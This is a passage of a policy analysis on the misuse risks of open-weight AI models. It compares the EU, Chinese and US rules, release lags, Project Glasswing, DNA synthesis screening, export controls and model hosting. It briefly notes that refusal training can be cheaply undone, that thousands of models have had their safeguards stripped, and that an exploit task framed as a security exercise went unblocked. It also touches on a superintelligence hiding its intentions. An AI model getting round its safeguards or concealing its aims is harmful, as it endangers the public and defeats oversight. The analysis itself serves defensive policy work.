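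Companies have some selfish reasons to be careful, because a developer linked to a disaster could lose customers and provoke new restrictions. Axios reported in August that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models. Such pressure seems more likely to produce visible precautions, such as a delay or a list of trusted partners, than an expensive change to the training data that outsiders can't see.

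### What the rules ask of developers

The European Union's AI Act covers both open-weight and closed models. In July 2025 the EU published the final version of its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. According to Özcan and colleagues, the Code advises all developers to adopt core technical safety measures before release. Because published models are so hard to monitor, it encourages developers who release weights to focus on pre-release safeguards, clear documentation, and warnings to people who build on their models. Mistral had reportedly committed to the Code.

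The Code is right to ask for safeguards before release, but this doesn't guarantee that they will be durable. Refusal training, for example, is a safeguard that someone can undo for a few dollars. The Code would help more if it required developers to show how their models behave after fine-tuning.

China's 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services also apply to both kinds of model. Özcan and colleagues write that the measures deal mainly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights, and less with testing for unexpected abilities. A company could satisfy content rules by training its model to refuse forbidden topics while leaving the underlying knowledge in the weights. Shanghai AI Lab's framework covers biological and chemical risks, but it comes from a research institute and isn't legally binding.

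Biden's 2023 executive order set reporting requirements for developers of advanced models, but Trump rescinded it in January 2025. By that summer, American developers had only voluntary guidelines from NIST, and Britain had no rules aimed at open-weight models either. At the Paris summit in February 2025, 64 signatories, not including the United States or Britain, endorsed open-source AI for the public without saying how to treat the most capable models.

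Özcan and colleagues propose that companies publish more capable models only after showing that they have dealt with the risks. They note that without a shared standard, one company can publish a model with minimal evaluation even if another considers it too dangerous to publish.

### The least protected model

Someone who wants help with a weapon doesn't have to use a model whose developer was careful. Let Hᵢ be the most help that person can get from model i, after removing whatever safeguards they are able to remove. The help available from all n published models is then

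H = max(H₁, H₂, …, Hₙ)

A safeguard that lowers one H makes no difference to this person unless that model was the most helpful.

A safeguard that every developer has to adopt seems unlikely to work. *Red Lines* (2026), a report on the security risks of Chinese AI, counts at least seven Chinese developers with strong open-weight systems. If each had a 90% chance of adopting the safeguard, independently of the others, the chance that all seven would is 0.9^7, or 48%. At 70% each, it is 8%. Including Western developers would lower the odds further.

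But the seven are not equally capable and don't reach a dangerous ability at the same time. Suppose five developers would reach it after 0, 2, 3, 6 and 12 months.

| Developers that adopt the safeguard | When an unprotected model appears |
|---|---|
| None | Month 0 |
| The fastest | Month 2 |
| The three fastest | Month 6 |
| The four fastest | Month 12 |
| All except the fastest | Month 0 |

The first unprotected model arrives six months later if the three fastest companies adopt the safeguard, but there is no delay if the fastest company refuses, even if four others adopt it. The fastest company therefore has to be persuaded first, and each further company adds only the time until the next holdout catches up. The delays in the table apply only if the safeguard works. If someone can undo it for $50, the protected models would delay only people who couldn't do that themselves or find an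 altered copy.

The leading developer's decision also matters more for some abilities than for others. In Z.ai's tests on CyberGym, which measures finding software flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 83.3% and Kimi K3 80.0%. Even a perfect safeguard on GLM-5.3 would have done little to stop an attacker from finding flaws, because the attacker could have switched to DeepSeek. On ExploitBench, which measures turning flaws into attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Kimi K3 32.2%. CAISI had independently scored Kimi K3 at 32%. An attacker denied GLM-5.3 would have had to use a noticeably weaker model for this, at least until another company caught up.

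Models that people have already downloaded set a minimum for H. If GLM-5.2, which refused none of SaferAI's dual-use biology tasks, is already dangerous in a given area, filtering its successors can only keep that danger from growing. The GLM-5.3 card on Hugging Face shows 410,074 downloads in one month, which is too many copies to recall.

Four or five companies might agree on a standard, but as training gets cheaper, dozens of developers may come to matter, and at least one will probably refuse it.

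Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, concludes that keeping dangerous models away from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle" and that governments should improve their cybersecurity instead. That is persuasive for hacking, where several companies already have similar models and models can learn the skill through practice. It is less persuasive for biology, because far fewer people want to make a biological weapon than want to break into a computer, and a model that wasn't trained on the relevant papers can't easily make up for the gap by trial and error.

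Most people use whatever model is popular rather than searching for the least protected one. Özcan and colleagues found that five of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face in July 2025 were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old. If the developers of such models adopted a safeguard, many ordinary users would be running protected versions within about a year. This would help with impulsive attackers, though it would do little against careful ones.

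Perhaps four companies would have to adopt a method for it to substantially reduce the risk from the most capable open-weight models. These are Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which develop the leading open-weight models that Hedlin names. A Western company that published an open-weight model of similar ability would also have to adopt the method. Anthropic would not have to, and nor would OpenAI for its closed models. All four Chinese companies are subject to the same government, which already regulates open-weight models, so a filtering requirement from the Chinese government could reduce this risk more than persuading every closed lab in San Francisco to adopt the method.

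## What the months of delay are worth

Open-weight models trail closed ones by some months whether or not their developers adopt any safeguards. AISI describes the lag in hacking ability as preparation time, because defenders with access to the best closed models can act before anyone can download an equivalent. The value of those months depends on how quickly people can build a defence.

### How long people go unprotected

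Suppose a closed model first shows a dangerous ability in month 0, and an open-weight model first shows the same ability in month L. People start work on a defence in month 0 and have it in place in month R. If R is less than L, the defence arrives in time. Otherwise, people go unprotected for R − L months. The table assumes a lag of six months, so L is 6.

| Defence | R, in months | Months unprotected |
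|---|---|---|
| One software fix | 0.5 | None |
| A software fix that takes the full 90 days | 3 | None |
| A rule on screening DNA orders | 18 | 12 |
| A vaccine, first authorised doses | 11 | 5 |
| A vaccine, a first dose for half the world | 22 | 16 |
| Better ventilation in a country's buildings | 60 (assumed) | 54 |

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the severe flaws Claude Mythos Preview finds take two weeks to patch on average, and that by convention whoever finds a flaw waits 90 days before publishing it.

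The screening figure is for an American rule that President Biden ordered in October 2023 and that federally funded scientists were due to start following in April 2025. The vaccine figures are for COVID-19. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, Britain authorised a vaccine that December, and about half the world's population had received a dose by November 2021. The five-year figure for ventilation is a guess.

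Even the vaccine figures are optimistic, because scientists working on COVID-19 knew which virus they were fighting. When a closed model becomes good at virology, defenders still don't know which pathogen an attacker will choose, so work on the right vaccine might not start until after an attack.

A longer lag helps some defences much more than others. Doubling the lag from six months to 12 would halve the unprotected period before the screening rule takes effect, but would shorten the wait for better ventilation only from 54 months to 48. Slow defences would gain far more from an early start than from any plausible delay in the models, and work on ventilation can begin before a dangerous closed model exists.

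If a defence would end the danger on a fixed date, Greenblatt's guess of 100,000 expected deaths a year implies that each extra month of delay before then would prevent about 8,300 expected deaths. If the guess is ten times too high, each month would prevent about 830.

### Whom a delay affects

A developer can prolong the wait by withholding a model's weights, but Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that this delays only people who have no other way to get a comparable model.

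Commey's mathematical model has three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as states and organised criminals, might steal weights, distil a closed model, buy access through a reseller or use a foreign release. Defenders, such as hospitals and the volunteers who maintain free software, often lack those options. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is easy to get.

A good enough substitute arrives at random, at a constant yearly rate of λ_S for sophisticated attackers and λ_D for defenders, so the average wait in years is one divided by the rate. Commey's example values of 0.95 and 0.70 give average waits of 1.05 years for the attackers and 1.43 years for the defenders. When a group has several independent routes to a substitute, their rates add up. For example, an attacker who would wait an average of two years for a successful theft and two years for a suitable foreign release would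 wait an average of one year for whichever came first.

AISI's lag of four to seven months between closed and open releases doesn't show how long attackers or defenders have to wait. A spy agency that steals a closed model doesn't need to wait for an open one. Another attacker may need a substitute for the closed model in only one part of the job, such as finding flaws. A small hospital may still be unable to use an open model long after its release, since Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3.

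If the developer keeps the weights private, the chance that a group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). Publishing immediately would raise the group's chance of having a capable model by that amount. With the example values, publication adds 39 percentage points after one year for sophisticated attackers, 50 for defenders, and nearly 100 for opportunistic attackers with no other route.

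So withholding a model can hold back defenders more than the most skilled attackers and still be worthwhile, if the opportunists would do enough harm. Commey compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions:

| Policy | Share of combinations in which it was best |
|---|---|
| Publish with ordinary safeguards | 43.6% |
| Give selected defenders early access, then publish | 31.3% |
| Keep the model under the developer's control | 18.3% |
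| Publish with minimal restrictions | 6.8% |

Keeping control was best in 2.5% of cases in the quarter of the range with the least opportunistic misuse, and in 38.2% in the quarter with the most. Commey chose the ranges for illustration, so these shares are not probabilities. The share for keeping control varied with the width of the ranges, from 7.7% to 32.3%.

The argument against withholding is strongest in hacking. After its July break-in, Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded attacker actions to analyse, and commercial models refused to help. Saxe (2026) adds in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that defenders outnumber attackers, have far more chips, and can check software before releasing it. Skilled attackers can already break into almost any organisation without AI, so they have less to gain from it.

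Withholding looks better in biology. States with weapons programmes already employ experts, so a release would most help people without expertise, and a single successful attack could be catastrophic. A vaccine developer who needs a model's full knowledge of virology could get it through vetted access. Commey's model can't show whether withholding is better, though, because the harm from a catastrophe is one of its inputs.

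### The chance of a head start

Giving defenders early access works only if they finish deploying their protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Commey gives the probability as

P = μ/(μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ))

where μ is the yearly rate at which defenders finish and τ is the length of early access in years. The table keeps λ_S at 0.95. Its first row uses Commey's example value for μ, and the other two use the screening and ventilation times from the first table.

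| Average time to deploy | Two weeks' early access | Six months | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 months | 9% | 60% | 72% |
| 18 months | 2% | 23% | 41% |
| 5 years | Under 1% | 8% | 17% |

On these assumptions, a two-week delay like Z.ai's would rarely be enough. Even unlimited early access often fails, because attackers may find another route first. The bottom row is too optimistic, because a constant rate implies that a five-year programme has almost a 10% chance of finishing within six months, and no national building programme is that quick.

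Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) proposes tying the length of early access to how well prepared defenders are, which makes more sense than setting a fixed number of weeks. The company would widen access in stages, and only when the evidence supported it. But its Inkling open-weight models were below the frontier, and it published them after concluding that they were unlikely to add material risk. A policy of waiting is harder to keep when the model is the best available and a competitor is about to publish.

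### Project Glasswing

Hacking is the one field where defenders have already had such a head start. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing, which gave access to the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced an expansion to about 150 more organisations in June.

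If GLM-5.3 counts as an equivalent, as Fasano and colleagues think, the head start lasted 143 days, until Z.ai published the weights on 28 August.

Companies that could fix their own software made good use of the time. By 22 May, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of the Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. According to a summary on jc-aiwiki, Epoch AI couldn't tell how much of the overall rise in discoveries came from the new model and how much came from a surge in spending.

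Open-source software, much of which depends on volunteers, fared worse. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects and by May had found 23,019 suspected flaws. Outside security firms checked most of a sample of 1,752 that the model had rated severe, and 91% were real. But a person had to confirm each flaw, report it and write a fix. By its own count, quoted in a post on the mailing list Openwall (2026), Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws by 22 May and knew of 97 patches. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

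Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust data it wouldn't release. Anthropic had already answered part of this by explaining that most of the 90-day reporting periods had not ended. They had ended by the time Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, looked at the figures almost five months after the launch. There were then 26,153 suspected flaws. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 of them (1.6%) as patched, but its detailed ledger showed only 202.

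Two weeks is therefore a poor estimate of R when thousands of flaws arrive together. Between the two counts, maintainers patched about three flaws a day. In May Anthropic expected its list to contain nearly 3,900 real and severe flaws, and patching those alone would take more than three years at that rate.

The backlog is less alarming than its size suggests. In one comparison, Claude rated 91.5% of the flaws as high or critical, but the maintainers rated only 51.3% that high. An attacker also has to find an unpublished flaw independently. The ledger includes 18 flaws that someone had patched before Anthropic reported them, so independent discovery does happen.

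### Firefox fixes before they reach users

Publishing a fix can help attackers, because the code change shows where the flaw was. Users remain vulnerable until the fix reaches them, a period known as the patch gap. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could take advantage of this gap.

The Epoch AI team imitated an unsophisticated attacker and used only information that was public when each version of Firefox came out. GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. The user only had to visit a web page for the attacker to read files on their computer. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. The team called the task a security exercise, and neither Z.ai nor any other provider blocked it.

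The $1,000 excludes most of the preparation. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including building a realistic test environment. Attacks on the latest versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw. Mozilla patched it on 27 October after the team reported it, which should make similar attacks harder. The team used about $100,000 of computing to try to attack Chrome and didn't succeed, but doesn't regard this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe.

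R and L are measured in days here. Firefox and Chrome now release updates weekly. If a published fix waits seven days for the next update and an attacker needs two days to turn it into an exploit, users are unprotected for five days, plus however long they take to install the update. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, and shipping them faster, neither of which requires Z.ai's cooperation.

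Attackers can exploit a new flaw quickly even when there is no known link to open-weight models. *GitLab Vulnerability Exploited One Day After Disclosure* (Arghire, 2026) reports that in September 2026 attackers began exploiting a critical flaw in GitLab, which many companies use to store their code, one day after the flaw was disclosed.

### Why biology is slower

A software company can send a fix to millions of customers at almost no cost, but vaccines need trials and factories, and someone has to install each air filter. A better closed model might help scientists design a vaccine sooner, but it can't do much to speed up the installation of filters. Nobody has measured the lag in biology, so the six months in the first table could be too long or too short.

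When serious attempts are rare, defenses are more likely to be in place before the first one. If attempts come at random about once every five years, the chance of at least one is 18% during the 12 unprotected months before the screening rule and 59% during the 54 months before better ventilation. Most attempts would fail.

Because competent biological attacks are rare, it is also hard to learn which defences work. Companies face hackers every day and soon find out which of their defences are weak. Biological defences may not be tested this way before they have to stop a competent attack, so people have to judge them from exercises and experiments.

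### Waiting for the first incident

Scott Alexander argues on Astral Codex Ten against fighting open weights yet, partly because he is counting on six months' warning from trustworthy closed models. He also has a political reason, which is that voters and politicians resist even the smallest sacrifice before a disaster and then overreact after it, as they did with the September 11 attacks and COVID-19. He expects that a campaign against open weights today would use up safety advocates' political influence and still fail, whereas governments would act without much prompting after a small AI-assisted attack.

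Alexander would rather use that influence to prevent AI takeover, because a superintelligent system would try to hide its intentions until no one could stop it, while human attackers are usually less careful.

The argument is plausible as a claim about politics, but it depends on what a government can still do after the incident. A ban would leave existing copies in circulation, so it would work only if those models were still far less dangerous than later ones. An American ban also wouldn't bind the Chinese companies that publish the leading models. A vaccine or ventilation programme begun after the first incident would take years to deliver.

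As Alexander acknowledges, AI might also improve so quickly that nobody attempts an attack while the models are still only slightly dangerous. Going from a twofold to a thousandfold effect takes almost nine doublings. If the effect doubled every 5.7 months, as the leading models' time horizon in hacking has, the rise would take a little over four years. With one attempt every five years on average, there would be a 43% chance of no attempt in that time.

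A seven-month jump like Mythos Preview's would raise the chance of no warning only from 43% to 48%, but if the whole rise took only six months, the chance would be 90%. Unless progress is that abrupt, the rarity of attempts does more than sudden jumps to reduce the chance of a warning.

The harm from biological misuse may also not grow by doublings. If a model helped someone kill two people instead of one with a poison that doesn't spread, that would give little warning of a model helping with a pathogen that does, so the first visible incident might be a large one.

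Alexander's fallback argument is that hacking would alarm governments first, and the autumn of 2026 was an early test of it. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a rush of critical flaws and reported break-ins that people called "Black October". Weeks earlier, Lambert had written that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview's weights had been public in April. Lambert still largely holds that view, but more nervously, and now thinks "fine" may be the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent change in how companies maintain software. The response Lambert describes came mainly from security teams patching as fast as they could, and it fell short of the government panic that Alexander's argument depends on.

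## Controls on DNA orders, materials and model distribution

People who sell or guard a weapon's ingredients can still refuse to hand them over, whatever an open-weight model can explain. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue that as the number of developers grows, it becomes less feasible to control which AI systems people build and who gets them. They want society to prepare for the AI abilities that will spread anyway.

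Such preparation could lower two terms in the formula for the added yearly chance of a pandemic, Δp = N × u × s. Controls on DNA lower u, the help a model gives each attempt, because knowing how to make a pathogen is less useful to someone who can't get the DNA. Early detection and vaccines lower s, the chance that a release becomes a pandemic. Halving both would cut the added risk to a quarter, which would reduce Greenblatt's guess of 100,000 expected deaths a year to 25,000. The reduction would apply to every open-weight model, including copies people have already downloaded.

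### How companies screen DNA orders

Biologists who need a particular piece of DNA usually enter its sequence on a company's website and receive the DNA by post. Companies that screen orders check both the sequence and the customer.

Screening software compares each short stretch of an ordered sequence with databases of DNA from dangerous pathogens and toxins. The 2024 US rules set the length of each stretch at 200 nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the rules let companies use commercial, open-source or in-house software. Companies could also exempt sequences that matched a dangerous organism but posed no known risk.

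A match doesn't prove bad intent, since a vaccine developer may have a good reason to order part of a virus. So staff have to find out who the customer is. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) suggests that companies with few resources start by confirming the customer's institutional email address, affiliation and delivery address. For riskier orders, a company can ask for licences or contact the biosafety officer at the customer's institution.

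Frontier AI labs had no part in inventing DNA order screening. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. Private groups wrote the first screening software in the mid-2000s, and the US government issued its first voluntary guidance in 2010. IBBIS, a nonprofit in Geneva, now offers a free, open-source screening tool called the Common Mechanism.

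### How much of the market screens

Zakaria and colleagues report that IBBIS found publicly identifiable screening at only 69 of more than 700 DNA providers worldwide. That figure, less than 10%, understates how much DNA is screened because it counts small and large firms equally. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) has long said that its members, who promise to screen, have about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. Some other companies may screen without advertising it.

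An attacker can order DNA from a company that doesn't screen, however small. Such companies can also be cheaper and faster because they skip the checks. In interviews across 15 African countries, researchers told IBBIS that the providers they used did little or no screening.

Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that funds biosecurity work, wants more than 80% of providers to screen both orders and customers by 2030 (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). If there are 700 providers, 80% would be 560 companies, about 490 more than IBBIS could identify.

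### The rules at the end of 2026

No major market yet requires every DNA company to screen its orders. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) compares the main jurisdictions. The United States has issued a new policy since the paper was published.

| Place | Rule | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| United States | National policy of November 2026, in full force from October 2027 | Recipients of federal life-science funding |
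| United Kingdom | Guidance of October 2024 | Nobody, because it is voluntary |
| European Union | Proposed Biotech Act, with adoption expected in 2027 | Nobody yet; later, every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU |
| New Zealand | Gene Technology Bill, stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms | Nobody yet |
| China | No national rule | Nobody, although large companies such as BGI screen as IGSC members |

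The EU's proposal is the strictest, with fines of up to 5% of a company's annual global revenue, but the U.S. policy will probably take effect first. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, scientists with federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more, verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

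The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in the customer's laboratory. These machines will have to block any job that a verified screening program hasn't authorised. NIST, the US standards agency, will test the programs and the suppliers. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years, even if only one of its researchers was responsible.

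A US rule on screening DNA orders will be in full force about 48 months after Biden called for one in October 2023, instead of the planned 36. The first stage of his rules was due to start on 26 April 2025. The second, which would have shortened the screened stretches of DNA from 200 nucleotides to 50, was due on 13 October 2026, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. On 5 May 2025, Trump ordered officials to replace the rules within 90 days, and they finished 15 months late. If an open-weight model had gained a dangerous ability six months after Biden's order, people would go without the full rule for 42 months instead of 30.

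Private buyers are the largest gap. A supplier with no federally funded customers has little reason to pay for screening, and *A risk-based framework* estimates that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens receives no federal money. In January 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* to close the gap. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* says the bill would cover all suppliers that sell to American customers and subject them to audits and adversarial testing. Major American DNA companies support legislation of this kind, presumably because it would bind competitors that don't currently pay for screening.

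An American law would also affect companies abroad, because the United States buys 30 to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA and foreign suppliers would have to screen orders to keep those customers. Mehta and Hopkins think the law could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders. It would not cover the other half, which people could still order from suppliers that don't sell to Americans.

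### How well screening has worked

Researchers posing as a fictitious organisation with no laboratory ordered pieces of the 1918 influenza virus genome from 38 providers. Of these, 36 shipped the pieces and two stopped the order. Membership of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) made hardly any difference, as 12 of 13 members and 24 of 25 non-members shipped them.

Screening software did much better in a test of AI-designed proteins, which researchers led by Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2025. They used protein-design tools to generate tens of thousands of altered versions of 72 harmful proteins, then checked whether four screening programs recognised the DNA that would encode them. The programs missed many, and the researchers told the software's makers before publishing. After an update, the programs caught an average of 97% of the designs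 judged most likely to work. The test was done entirely on computers, so nobody knows how many of the missed designs would have been harmful.

Wittmann's team tested whether software can recognise a dangerous sequence, while the influenza test checked whether a company would ship one. Better software won't help if a company ignores its warnings or never asks whether the customer has a laboratory. The 97% figure also comes from one set of designs. Zakaria and colleagues report that the updated programs varied in performance on a later, harder test, and that some kinds of order were still a significant challenge.

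A high detection rate may not be enough if refused customers can try other providers. Sentinel Bio wants 90% of providers to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. If each provider caught a dangerous order 90% of the time, independently of the others, someone who tried five would have a 41% chance of getting it from at least one. If every provider reported refusals to the police, there would be a 90% chance that the first order led to an investigation. The new American requirement to report flagged orders may therefore do as much good as the screening.

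The strongest objection is that AI might weaken this barrier too. Monrad and colleagues write that AI agents could make many current screening methods inadequate unless they are updated. They also say that, because of new laboratory techniques, companies can no longer rely on checking only gene-length orders. They have championed screening for years and are funding better software, but they are prepared to give it a lower priority if it turns out less robust than they hoped. They also know of nobody who works full-time on securing benchtop machines.

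The law may also lag behind. *AI Can Already Evade DNA Synthesis Screening* (2026), a review of the Cotton and Klobuchar bill, objects that its screening provisions don't address AI-designed sequences. NTI wants Congress to authorise NIST to test screening programs against such sequences. Outside researchers have already supplied tests of this kind without help from a frontier lab.

### Chemicals, explosives and nuclear material

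Governments controlled the ingredients of chemical weapons long before AI chatbots existed. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which 193 countries have joined, governments declare the factories that handle listed chemicals, and international inspectors visit them. Many countries also require export licences for these chemicals. These controls work best against large programmes, because inspectors are much more likely to notice an industrial plant than a small purchase.

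Nuclear material has the tightest controls. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks countries' accounts of their uranium and plutonium, while national regulators license radioactive sources. But inspectors need a government's cooperation, and North Korea expelled them in 2009. The agency's code on securing radioactive sources also isn't legally binding.

Controls on explosives depend on retailers as well as governments. Since 2021, EU rules have barred shops from selling certain ingredients to the public above set concentrations without a licence, and shops must report suspicious purchases within 24 hours. The US security programme for high-risk chemical plants lapsed in July 2023 when Congress failed to renew it. The main objection to stricter rules is that many of these chemicals have ordinary uses, so banning them all would inconvenience a lot of people. Explosives controls probably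 matter more often than the other controls because, as CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* points out, terrorist groups tend to choose cheap, reliable methods.

A model adds less risk when materials are hard to get. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of getting the knowledge right and a 5% chance of obtaining the materials, for a combined chance of 2.5%. A model that guaranteed the right knowledge would raise the combined chance to at most 5%. If better controls then cut the chance of obtaining the materials to 1%, the combined chance would fall to 1%, below the 2.5% before the model existed.

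These controls did not come from AI safety research and can work without it. The research could still help regulators keep their lists current, for example by checking whether models suggest substitutes that the lists don't cover.

### Detecting and treating an outbreak

If a pathogen gets past every earlier barrier, the damage depends on how soon somebody notices. When infections double every three days, an outbreak noticed nine days sooner is one-eighth the size. Laboratories can sequence genetic material in wastewater and look for anything spreading unusually fast. SecureBio, the nonprofit that tested GPT-5.5, also works on this.

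Masks and clean indoor air help against almost any airborne disease, so governments can prepare them without guessing which pathogen an attacker will choose. Vaccines are more specific and take longer. Health agencies and hospitals have to pay for these defenses, which mostly use methods from universities and nonprofits, and it is hard to keep up the spending through years when nothing happens. Warnings also help only if officials act on them.

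### Hosting sites and cloud companies

In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a disaster has already happened and work backwards to its causes. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026), by Casper and several co-authors, applies this method to terrorism. It examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments may contribute to the first major cyber, biological or chemical attack using AI, and ends with nine falsifiable predictions.

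A disaster could result from the combined failures of developers, hosting sites and governments, so it is useful to look at all three. For example, a developer might publish a model without checking what it can do after fine-tuning. A hosting site might then leave up a copy to which somebody has restored knowledge of dangerous viruses, and a government might let a private buyer order DNA from a company that doesn't screen orders. If an attack followed, a better choice by any of the three might have prevented it.

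Casper counted about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that people have altered to remove safeguards. Hosting sites could easily find many of them because their makers label them openly. Banning only the copies with restored weapons knowledge would anger fewer honest users than deleting all the altered models, but a site would have to test models to enforce the ban, because the labels wouldn't show which ones contain that knowledge.

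A site can block exact copies of a deleted file by comparing digital fingerprints, but even slight fine-tuning produces a different fingerprint. Outside researchers are still working on ways to recognise altered models.

When a site has to delete a model, speed matters more than accuracy. At the rate of 410,074 downloads a month recorded for GLM-5.3, a model would be downloaded about 96,000 times if the site took a week to delete it. Many of those downloads would be repeats by automated systems, but anyone who saved a copy could upload the model elsewhere.

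Cloud companies can do more, because the largest models need more chips than most people own. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) notes that people can run open-weight models on their own machines or through a cloud company, and that labs often offer this service for models they trained. A company that hosts a model can filter requests and ban users, as the owner of a closed model does. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues for this approach on the grounds that firms providing access are often best placed to act.

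It does nothing about someone who runs a model at home. A customer who rents whole machines instead of a ready-made service also keeps the text private, although the cloud company still knows who is paying. Moonshot recommends 64 or more AI chips for Kimi K3, which puts a private copy beyond most individuals for now. That barrier will weaken as smaller models reach the abilities of today's largest ones.

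### Where export controls can work

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Lawfare, this was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model rather than to chips.

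Within days of the Commerce Department's order, Z.ai had published GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets anyone use it, and Rio de Janeiro's city government had published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The department lifted the order after nearly three weeks, once Anthropic had agreed to extra safeguards. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold*, concludes that the restriction was hard to sustain while people could get comparable abilities elsewhere. That seems right for general usefulness, but GLM-5.2 was well behind Mythos in hacking, so the order did withhold some hacking ability.

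The legal basis was also uncertain. According to the Harvard Law Review, nobody has settled whether a company exports anything when a person abroad sends a question to a model and gets a reply.

Anthropic could obey the June order because it ran the models on servers it controlled, but no equivalent order could switch off GLM-5.2 on a private computer. Khawam therefore looks to chokepoints once weights are public. By that reasoning, controls should target things an attacker still has to get from somebody else, such as AI chips, rented computing or laboratory equipment.

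American rules have generally not restricted published weights. *The Open Weight Paradox* describes how the Biden administration's January 2025 rule covered certain closed weights but excluded public ones. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. A government could instead require developers to get a licence before publishing weights. Just Security objects that developers would then have to check their users' identities, which would end open access while doing little about domestic misuse. A licence requirement might also face a free-speech challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech and recommends building in First Amendment protections either way.

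Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) warn in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* that export controls meant to stop the spread of biological weapons may be increasing the danger.

Chinese rules matter more for the best open-weight models, since Chinese companies publish them. On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft would exempt technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports.

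Under the exemption, the draft would not affect GLM-5.3 or any other model people can already download. The exemption doesn't obviously cover unreleased models. If publishing new weights counts as an export, a company might need permission first, and officials could ask for evidence that it had filtered the training data or tested the model after fine-tuning. Outside researchers have already developed methods for both.

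The draft may never lead to such checks. China's commerce ministry named preventing misuse as one aim, but it also said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable, and simplified licensing could become a formality. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026). Officials could learn of a planned model export this way without anyone having to test the model's knowledge of viruses.
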